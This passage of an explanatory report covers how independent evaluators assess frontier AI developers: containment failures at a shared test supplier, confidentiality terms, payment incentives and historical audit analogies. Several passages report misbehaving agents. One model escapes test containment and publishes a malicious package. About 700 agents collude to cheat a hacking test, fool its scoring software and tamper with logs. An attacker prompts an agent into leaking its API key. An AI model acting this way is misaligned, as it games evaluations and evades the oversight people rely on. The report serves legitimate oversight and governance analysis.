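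The four developers were rivals with separate staff and different models, but their supplier's mistake still affected all of them. The mistake was hard to notice because it rarely caused incidents. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. The earliest known case went undetected for about six months. Anthropic found the problem on 23 and 24 July, when it searched its records after the Hugging Face attack, and told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular notified OpenAI two days later and Google at the end of the month. A shared supplier can therefore also warn its customers quickly once someone finds a fault.

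These were failures to contain the models and do not prove that four developers received wrong capability scores. Anthropic found its first three incidents in 6 of 141,006 runs, too few to change an average much. Still, an unplanned internet connection could raise a score by letting a model look things up, or lower it by distracting the model from its real target. Neither Anthropic's July account nor OpenAI's discusses any effect on scores.

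The incidents also show that models can make the opposite mistake of taking the real world for a test. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026. When Anthropic questioned Opus 4.6 about the January incident, the model said in 79 per cent of its answers that the real system had been built for the exercise, as SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports.

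### Two governments testing one model

Government institutes have also tested models together, and their results have not always matched. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1. The model did better than every other model in the comparison on the American institute's public hacking challenges, but worse than the best of them on the British institute's apprentice-level challenges. The British set included many private tasks, and each institute used its own set-up.

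Both results could be right, because different selections of tasks test different skills, and o1 was particularly good at some cryptography problems in the American set. The disagreement was more informative than either score, since a reader with only the American result might have concluded that o1 was a clear advance in hacking.

To find the cause of such a disagreement, each institute could run the other's tasks in its own set-up. If both got high scores on one set of tasks and low scores on the other, the difference would come from the tasks. If one institute got higher scores on both sets, the likely cause would be its tools or its skill at elicitation. The international network of AI safety institutes has run joint exercises since 2024, mainly to study questions of method like these, not to certify models.

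### Common standards and different methods

Standard methods would make such results easier to compare, but they could also lead every assessor to miss the same problems. OpenAI's playbook tries to distinguish when a common set-up is useful from when it is harmful. For comparing two models, it recommends fixed tasks, scoring and budgets, with the same harness or a fixed set of harnesses. For finding the most a model can do, it recommends the strongest credible set-up for that model. For testing safeguards, it recommends a set-up that matches the attacker evaluators have in mind, including any special tools the attacker would build.

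The budget of tokens (the units of text that models process) can matter as much as the harness. When UK AISI raised the limit in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising. If a shared standard had set the budget at 10 million, every evaluator who followed it would have understated the model's ability. OpenAI wants reports to describe such a score as a lower bound.

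OpenAI asks outside capability testers to run at least a baseline of its models through Codex, its own software for coding agents, and gives them guidance on elicitation. This should prevent the worst errors, such as testing a model without tools that ordinary customers have. But evaluators then start from the developer's idea of how to get the best out of the model. Teams with little time may stop there, and they would all miss anything OpenAI had missed. Because Codex is only a minimum, this danger comes more from short deadlines than from the rule itself.

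The playbook does not specify how outsiders should test for misalignment, the area in which a mistake shared by evaluators may be hardest to discover. Standardising these tests would be premature while nobody knows which method works. It would also give developers a fixed target, and models could become better at recognising the tests.

Evaluators gain little from inventing their own ways to isolate test machines, so they can share rules for containing models. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for training and testing AI agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes advice to restrict network access to an approved list and to assume that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. Standard reporting is equally useful, because readers can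 judge whether two assessors are independent only if both disclose their framework, grader, tasks, budget and suppliers.

Los Alamos and Livermore combine agreed terms with separate codes, and AI assessors could do something similar. They might all run a small common set of tasks, so that readers could compare their results, but spend most of their time on their own tests. Doing badly on the common set would suggest that an assessor had a weak set-up. If that assessor's own tests still found something the others had missed, the difference probably came from the tests rather than a stronger set-up.

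### Keeping assessors from copying one another

The easiest precaution is for assessors to record their first judgements separately. Each could give a neutral body its estimate, its main concerns and the evidence for them before it sees the others' work or the developer's conclusion. They could then discuss their findings and correct misunderstandings. Discussion may well improve the final answer, but agreement reached that way is not additional evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI used roughly this order in 2025, when they ran their tests separately and exchanged findings before publication. However, recording judgements separately does not remove errors that come from a shared tool or benchmark.

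Whoever commissions the assessments could require assessors to use different methods. With three assessors, one might have to write new tasks, another to have people instead of a language model mark the most important transcripts, and the third to search records of real use instead of running tests. These approaches would fail for different reasons. Searching records also avoids the problem of evaluation awareness, as long as the model behaves naturally at work and the records are complete. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that changing only the brand of the grader, though easy to require, would achieve little.

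Rotating assessors brings in people who have not yet accepted the usual assumptions. But a new team may spend weeks learning a developer's systems and miss problems that its predecessor would have recognised. Replacing one assessor at a time would preserve some of the old team's knowledge. Rotation would not have helped a developer that moved from another evaluator to Irregular while Irregular's test machines were misconfigured, so customers also need to know what infrastructure a new assessor uses.

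SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes that every test leave a record of what ran and under which configuration, so that an evaluator that later found a fault could tell each customer which results were affected. Anthropic had to search transcripts to find its incidents. In its second, wider search, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged.

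## Confidentiality agreements and the right to publish dissent

An assessor that finds a fault can warn the public only if its agreement with the developer allows it to. Developers normally ask outsiders to sign a confidentiality agreement before showing them unreleased models or internal records. Assessors with deeper access therefore tend to have better evidence but less freedom to publish it.

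### What each clause can suppress

| Clause | What it covers | What it can keep from the public |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The models, records, dates and questions the assessor may examine | Any fault outside those limits |
| Prior review | Whether the developer sees a draft first | Nothing directly, though an assessor may soften a draft to stay on good terms |
| Approval | Whether the developer must consent to publication | The whole report, or any conclusion in it |
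| Redaction | The details the developer may remove | The evidence behind a conclusion |
| Describing a redaction | Whether the assessor may reveal that something is missing and how much it matters | The fact that the published evidence is incomplete |
| Staff conversations | Whom the assessor may talk to, and whether it may use what they say | Problems that staff know about but have not written down |
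| Delay | How long the developer may hold a report back | A warning, until after the decision it might have changed |
| Termination | Who may end the work early, and what happens to unfinished findings | Findings that the developer sees coming |

A developer can also withhold evidence without redacting anything, by leaving it out of its own report. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, it saw the full text and assessed the company's redactions against four criteria, including their scope. Anthropic's February 2026 argument about automated research contained no specific redactions for METR to assess, but it relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that the company had not published. METR did not review whether leaving this material out was appropriate.

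### How selective silence misleads readers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that assessors examine 100 models and find a serious fault in 30. Developers block 15 of the 30 unfavourable reports, and 10 of the 70 favourable ones because they contain trade secrets. Of the 75 published reports, 15, or 20 per cent, describe a serious fault. Even if every published report is accurate, together they understate the true rate of 30 per cent.

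If each assessment had been announced before it began, readers would know that 25 reports were missing. Fifteen of those 25 describe a serious fault, so a model with a missing report has a 60 per cent chance of having one, twice the average. Readers would not know this figure, but they would have good reason to be suspicious. Permission to describe a redaction helps readers of a single report in the same way.

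A right of approval can also cancel the benefit of hiring several assessors. Three good independent assessors may together miss fewer than 1 per cent of flaws. But if the developer blocks all reports of half the flaws they find, the public gets no warning of roughly half of all flaws. A fourth assessor on the same terms would hardly change this.

Evaluators also limit what their own staff can say. As of February 2026, METR told its staff not to comment on developers based on non-public information. Staff could point out that a company's safety framework lacked something METR recommended, but outside official communications they were to avoid saying, for example, that no company was close to some capability. METR also warns that staff could accidentally reveal confidential information by confirming that METR lacks access to something, because listeners could work out by elimination what it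 does have access to. METR's silence about a company therefore doesn't mean that it is satisfied with that company.

### What recent agreements allow

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about the evaluation. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was only to protect confidential information and intellectual property, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

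METR's main conclusions were reassuring, so the case does not show whether the informal understanding would have held if they had been alarming. It is also unclear why a communications team needed to approve the post, since engineers and lawyers are better able to recognise a trade secret.

Anthropic gave evaluators better terms in October 2026. Shortly before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published. METR had publicly asked developers for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic then described three tiers of access, with only METR in the highest. OpenAI followed in November with separate agreements for four assessors. thezvi collected the terms of these agreements from the organisations' announcements.

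| Agreement | Work and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | Tests of one model through an API, including its raw reasoning | OpenAI must approve the post |
| Anthropic, lowest tier, including SecureBio | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve |
| Anthropic, middle tier | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic may redact, and evaluators may challenge the redactions publicly |
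| Anthropic, highest tier, METR | Six people with access like that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Similar to the middle tier, with no veto over findings on risks, incidents or practices |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Six people for four months, studying whether models could covertly work against their developer | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
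| OpenAI and METR, November 2026 | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards; a broader study of monitoring is not yet settled | No separate terms in the published accounts |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | No results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal computations during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish some |

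The right to publish without approval does not guarantee that readers can check the result. According to *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, UA.News' summary of a TechCrunch article, Anthropic may request removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. If these October terms applied to METR's November report on automated research, Anthropic interpreted them more broadly than this list suggests, because it cut information that could help rivals. METR could still publish its disagreement with Anthropic about the warning threshold, which a developer with a veto could have prevented.

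Apollo's agreement has an unusual rule that bars it from publishing information based on what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that and explain how it limits the conclusions. Suppose an employee mentioned that a monitor had been off for a weekend, and no record showed it. The rule would stop Apollo from publishing what might be one person's mistake, but it would also let OpenAI withhold confirmation of an embarrassing fact, and readers would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

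OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). These may all be legitimate reasons, but an assessor who cannot see the withheld material has little chance of telling whether OpenAI is using them as a pretext.

### Whether OpenAI's terms meet Altman's pledge

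OpenAI's critics judge the November terms against Sam Altman's promise of "employee-like access" by comparing them with an ordinary employee's working day. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx thought assessors find their blind spots through such conversations.

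Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, has written that he watched outside auditors negotiate with the company for small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening when Altman had already made a public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's first assessment would be narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

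OpenAI responds that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet and that this is a first phase. Its head of frontier assurance, Lama Ahmad, argued that the company was giving assessors deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for important safety claims. ITPro reports that OpenAI offers resources including source code, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and OpenAI expects to deepen the arrangements over time. The company presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord, which required independent assessment but not employee-level access.

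The November terms fall short of the pledge as Altman worded it. An employee does not usually need permission to discuss work with a colleague, and an assessor on a six-week project has little time to learn whom to ask. The access may still be enough for some narrower questions. Transluce, for instance, may not need Slack to judge whether a set of alignment tests covers the important cases. But an assessor checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices would need to know what staff were doing, and none of the four assessments covers that question. OpenAI could still meet the pledge in a later phase.

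### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI had already let outsiders investigate a major failure. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the July attack on Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra were METR staff, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was a METR contractor. OpenAI gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

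They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned board. About 700 joined the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on any of its tasks. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring software into accepting their cheats, including by trying to tamper with logs.

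Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked for an analysis of events from 7 to 13 July only. The online version of the investigators' report covers 26 June to 13 July, so they apparently looked at some earlier events too. OpenAI's own report covered the days after the attack, so the investigators did not give an independent account of how the company responded.

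The investigators also could not show how typical the incident was. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI can contest these allegations. If they are true, the investigation missed most of the problem because its scope was limited to one incident, even though the investigators described that incident in 91 pages.

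The investigators began by stating that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. METR had opened its Frontier Risk Report with a similar statement about four developers. Given these statements, readers still have to trust the evaluators' judgement of what was important, but need not guess whether a hidden passage contradicts the published findings.

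The investigators worked without pay. METR does not accept compensation for such projects, though its *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies provide access and tokens, which are worth money.

That same summer, METR and Redwood accepted much tighter terms for another project at OpenAI. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each organisation tested the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published the summary in October.

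The monitoring project had a stronger security reason for secrecy, because a detailed list of flaws could help someone attack the system. But the Hugging Face attack was also public before the investigation ended, so OpenAI could no longer hide that it had happened and may have gained more from a credible account of it. If developers are most open about failures that are already public, outside investigations will reveal least about undisclosed ones.

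Some people therefore want investigations that a developer cannot refuse. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticised OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested that legislation could require this for incidents above a certain severity if companies did not grant it voluntarily.

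### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

OpenAI said an internal investigation found the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. In a statement quoted in the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm. OpenAI did not publish details of what they had done.

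The researchers believe this explanation was a pretext. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no specifics and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He suspected he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni recalled being told in his exit call that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing intellectual property and invited OpenAI to send the researchers any specific concerns directly, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

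The three warned in a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and other oversight groups that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They urged the company to keep working with outside evaluators and to protect open discussion between its safety researchers and those elsewhere. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to third-party evaluation.

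Outsiders cannot tell who is right without the evidence, and OpenAI may have legal reasons not to publish it. But an employee who sees a colleague lose a job after working with METR, without knowing why, may decide to tell assessors as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce this fear by giving staff a written rule on what they may share with an assessor and promising not to punish anyone who follows it. UA.News reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

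### The developers' case for secrecy

Anthropic sees embedded evaluators as a way to be accountable without publishing evidence that could help malicious actors or competitors, since evaluators can examine that evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. METR considers it very reasonable for developers to check evaluation reports for accidental disclosures.

Evaluators have made security mistakes of their own. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier in the year. In one of them, in March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server when a fault in an AI-written app disabled the login check, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker prompted an agent to reveal its API key and over three weeks used up credits worth about $600,000 that a developer had given METR. METR did not notice sooner because it was used to heavy traffic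 from its own evaluations.

In May, METR learned that attackers who might be seeking access to frontier models were probing its systems. Around the same time, its public transcript viewer had a bug that could expose unpublished evaluation data. METR had meant to keep data from sensitive models out of the database, but had accidentally included some of their outputs. An outside security researcher found and reported the bug. The attackers had briefly tested the same entry point, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug.

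METR believes nobody took sensitive information in either incident. It hired a security lead and separated its public services from its internal systems. It also showed its post about these failures to several AI companies before publication and made minor wording changes in response.

These incidents are a good argument for limiting what evaluators can take away with them. In the monitoring project, METR and Redwood's researchers worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left its premises, so someone who stole METR's passwords would not have found OpenAI's code on METR's machines. The incidents are a much weaker argument for letting developers approve evaluators' conclusions, because a veto on publication does not prevent theft. A developer can protect a trade secret by removing the sentence that contains it, without removing the judgement that a risk is too high.

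Commercial secrets are harder to separate from evidence about risk. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written in a personal capacity, Ajeya Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, because others can do little with a verdict alone. Competitors learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, since sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult. Published evidence would let them try those methods on their own systems. It would also let scientists outside the industry challenge the conclusions, and help everyone see which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to developers.

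The same details may also help a competitor build a more capable model. A precise account of how Anthropic uses AI to speed up research would be valuable evidence about risk, but it would probably also be useful to Anthropic's rivals. Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to negotiate redactions. For example, she and her colleagues published their methods for the Hugging Face report, but not their prompts or code. Her argument is strongest for evidence about safeguards and incidents, because competitors who copied what they read would probably make their models safer.

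### Dissent that reaches a regulator or a board

A developer could keep sensitive evidence from the public but let evaluators take it to someone with the power to act. American law has a similar arrangement for nuclear weapons, under which a laboratory red team's criticism can reach Congress in classified form. An AI developer's agreement with an evaluator could let the evaluator send an unredacted dissent to the developer's board, a regulator or both without asking for approval. The developer could then cite trade secrets to keep the dissent from competitors, but not from the people responsible for overseeing the company.

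OpenAI's board may be a suitable recipient for an evaluator's warning. When California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure, its directors took on a duty to consider only the company's mission when making safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026) describes this as the most important of 20 concessions that the states' attorneys general obtained. If directors received a written warning, they could not later claim ignorance, and the attorneys general could ask what they had done about it. But the board could disagree with the warning and do nothing, without any outsider knowing.

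A regulator can do more if it has the legal powers to respond and technical staff who understand the warning. But it might ignore a dissent for political reasons, or overreact to one. A private channel to officials would make decisions like the June export controls on Anthropic's models better informed, but it wouldn't make them easier for the public to examine.

Private dissent would also bias the public record, as in the invented example. One remedy is to publish the fact of a dissent without its content. The evaluator could announce that it had sent a serious disagreement to the board and the regulator on a certain date, and the developer would have a fixed time to answer. If the recipients did not respond by then, the evaluator could publish its conclusion, removing only details that would help an attacker or a competitor. The developer could still delay bad news somewhat, but it could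 no longer keep the disagreement secret.

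## What payment, selection and rivalry do to an assessor's judgement

An assessor with full freedom to publish may still avoid writing anything its client would dislike. In most auditing, the company under review chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor known for leniency can expect more work. In the best experiment on this problem, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues stopped factories from choosing or paying their own pollution auditors for two years and measured what changed (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

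### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits each plant three times a year, samples its air and water, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The plant normally hires the auditor. An honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800), but plants paid 24,000 on average. Auditors and plants both said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At such prices, some auditors were probably making up their readings.

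Working with the regulator, the researchers moved about half of 473 plants to a new system:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

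Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the limit for airborne particles, with 73 per cent just below it. According to the re-checks, 59 per cent were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the old system's readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80 per cent, though auditors still reported a suspicious number of readings just below the limit.

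Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from more honest firms joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audits, average emissions from plants in the new system were 0.21 standard deviations lower than from the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants had the most to fear because they faced the regulator's harshest penalties. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. More truthful audits probably reduced pollution because they would be read by a regulator that could impose serious penalties.

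Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests the pay mattered, but that comparison was not randomised. They also argue that the reforms depend on one another, because re-checks do little if an auditor still needs a reputation for leniency to get hired, and raising the fee won't help much if a plant can add a bribe to it.

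### What carries over to AI

The central pool is the easiest measure to apply to AI evaluation, because a developer can pay into a fund as easily as it can pay an evaluator. The pool's managers would also have to be independent, because managers appointed by developers might favour evaluators that gave the industry little trouble.

Random assignment is harder to apply to frontier AI. Gujarat had more than 30 auditing firms that could do much the same job, whereas the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. A lottery that sent a biosecurity group to search for sabotage would be worse than letting the developer choose an assessor with the right expertise. But a neutral body could pick at random from the two or three evaluators competent in a field, or appoint one directly. This would still stop a developer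 from shopping for a lenient assessor, provided that the developer had to give access to whoever was chosen.

Re-checking is the hardest part to copy in AI assessment. A college could measure a chimney's smoke again ten days later with the same equipment. A second AI assessor can similarly rerun a capability test or check whether a monitor was on during a given week, but nobody can re-measure whether a model would sabotage its developer next year. Planted faults are a partial substitute, because whoever planted them knows what an assessor should find.

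Assessors who do fewer assessments are also less likely to have one re-checked. If each audit has a 20 per cent chance of a re-check, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one re-checked. At the same rate, an AI evaluator that slants all four of its assessments in a year has only a 59 per cent chance. Raising that to 90 per cent would mean re-checking about 44 per cent of assessments, which is a lot of work when each takes weeks, although there would be few of them.

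Paying AI assessors for accuracy would be risky for now. If nobody can measure accuracy, a fund would reward something easier to count, such as the number of faults reported, and get false alarms. It would be safer to use assessors' results on planted faults to decide whom to appoint next.

### Donations, free access and commercial work

METR funds its work mainly with donations. CNBC (2026) reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. It refuses money from AI companies and their executives, which removes the most direct financial pressure, but its donors can still raise doubts about its independence. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics question that independence, citing METR's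 links with people who work at Anthropic or have invested in it. Such ties give a developer that dislikes METR's conclusions an easy way to dismiss them. They are not evidence that METR has softened a finding, and its review of Anthropic's staff survey was severe.

Evaluators that refuse cash may still accept free use of models. AVERI turns down money from frontier developers and their executives but takes API credits from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Such credits can be valuable; METR lost about $600,000 worth to an attacker. Charging an evaluator to test a model would make little sense, because the fee would go to the company under review. But a developer that can stop the credits has some of the same influence as one that pays the evaluator a fee. Taking credits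 from six companies makes AVERI less dependent on any one of them.

Commercial evaluators have to think about their next contract. Vals AI, the company whose military simulations Anthropic disputed, has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor will wonder whether its business would "dry up" after an unfavourable report. An evaluator could also hope to be bought. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but an offer of that size would put far more at stake for an assessor than its fee.

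Developers can also influence which individuals assess them. Mother Jones reported that several of OpenAI's November agreements require the company's approval for each member of the outside team. Security checks on people who will see unreleased models are reasonable, but an open-ended power of approval can also keep critics out, because an evaluator may avoid an argument by not proposing the developer's harshest critic. A developer could instead state its security criteria in advance and give a written reason for each rejection.

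### Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator on 18 September 2026, six days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring evaluators inside the company. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes attacking models to find faults, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, though it thinks funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

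Accenture and Anthropic already did business together. In December 2025, Anthropic announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, with about 30,000 Accenture staff to be trained on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture's consultants help other companies adopt the models that its evaluators now assess, so a damaging finding could hurt Accenture's own sales.

The day Anthropic announced the appointment, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". As The Straits Times reported, they wanted evaluators to meet at least these conditions:

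- no frontier AI company owns or governs them;
- they have no other significant commercial business with such companies;
- they accept no payment or other reward that depends on what they find.

Accenture's appointment appears to fail the second condition, a conflict that Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* also pointed out. Gujarat's accuracy pay should be allowed because a bonus for matching an independent re-check rewards bad news and good news equally, although a strict reading of the last condition might rule it out as well.

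There is still a case for using Accenture. It has far more staff than METR, which employs fewer than 50 people full time, so it could help with the problem of scale that Krell described. It is also large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will also work for other developers and that Anthropic planned to name more evaluators. Accenture could be useful for routine checks of safeguards, while an assessor that sells nothing built on Claude could review the most consequential claims.

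Anthropic's planned $1 billion comes to $200 million a year, nearly three times what METR raised in six months. So a single developer could finance a substantial pool, but letting someone else decide which evaluator gets the money would be a harder concession.

### What the audit laws leave to developers

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party for a yearly compliance audit. The developer therefore chooses and pays the auditor, as the plants did in Gujarat before the experiment. The White House accord is voluntary and encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". It creates no body to assign auditors, so the choice is again left to the companies.

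In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic had endorsed the bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day Newsom signed them. The idea of independent verification organisations comes largely from Fathom, a policy non-profit, which proposed a marketplace in which the government would license them to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. In such a marketplace, developers choose among the licensed organisations and pay them.

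Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on large developers for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". Gujarat's experience suggests that licensing alone will not prevent this. Before the experiment, the state certified auditors and required them to renew every two years. It limited each team to 15 plants a year, barred a firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and could decertify anyone who filed a false report. Auditors still falsified readings on a large scale, partly because the regulator seldom checked them.

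A licensing state could add the safeguards Gujarat lacked by assigning organisations to developers, collecting the fees itself and repeating some of the organisations' work. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the federal FRONTIER Act in July 2026, with drafting help from Fathom. The bill would also use independent verification organisations, and legislators could still add these safeguards to it.

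### Sceptics with a brief

Better ways of paying and selecting assessors might make them more willing to disagree with a developer. Another approach is to appoint people because they disagree, which the US government tried in 1976 with its estimates of Soviet nuclear forces.

After critics accused the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) of underestimating the Soviet missile programme, George H. W. Bush, then its director, agreed to let panels of outsiders examine the same secret evidence as the government's analysts and write competing assessments. Two panels dealt with the technical questions of missile accuracy and air defence. A third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, dealt with Soviet strategic aims and became famous as Team B. The panel acknowledged in its report that the organisers had picked some members because they took a darker view of the Soviet threat than most intelligence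 analysts.

As expected, Team B reached a more alarming conclusion, and parts of it were badly wrong. It expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, about twice as many as it actually had. It also found no sign that the Soviet navy had deployed a way of detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that the navy might have done so anyway. An assessor of AI would make the same mistake by treating a model's clean record as a sign of skilful sabotage.

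Pipes fairly criticised the CIA's analysts for tending to assume that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. But the exercise was poorly designed to separate that criticism from Team B's exaggerations. The CIA sent relatively junior analysts to argue with senior figures such as Paul Nitze, a former deputy defence secretary. Team B's conclusions then leaked to newspapers, and people treated a brief for one side as a rival estimate. A CIA review in 1989 found that the agency's own estimates from 1974 to 1986 had overstated how fast Soviet forces would modernise. Team B had therefore pushed an estimate that was already too high even higher.

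A developer that invited only its fiercest critics to review a risk report would risk getting reviews biased against it, while inviting only friendly reviewers would bias the reviews in its favour. Inviting some of each is better, though it doesn't guarantee that they will resolve their disagreements.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed about AI risk to find out why they disagreed, a method called adversarial collaboration. It recruited 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). Over eight weeks they read and discussed one another's arguments and revised their forecasts, and many of them worked on this for dozens of hours.

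Neither group moved far towards the other. At the end, the typical worried participant put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the typical sceptic at 0.12 per cent.

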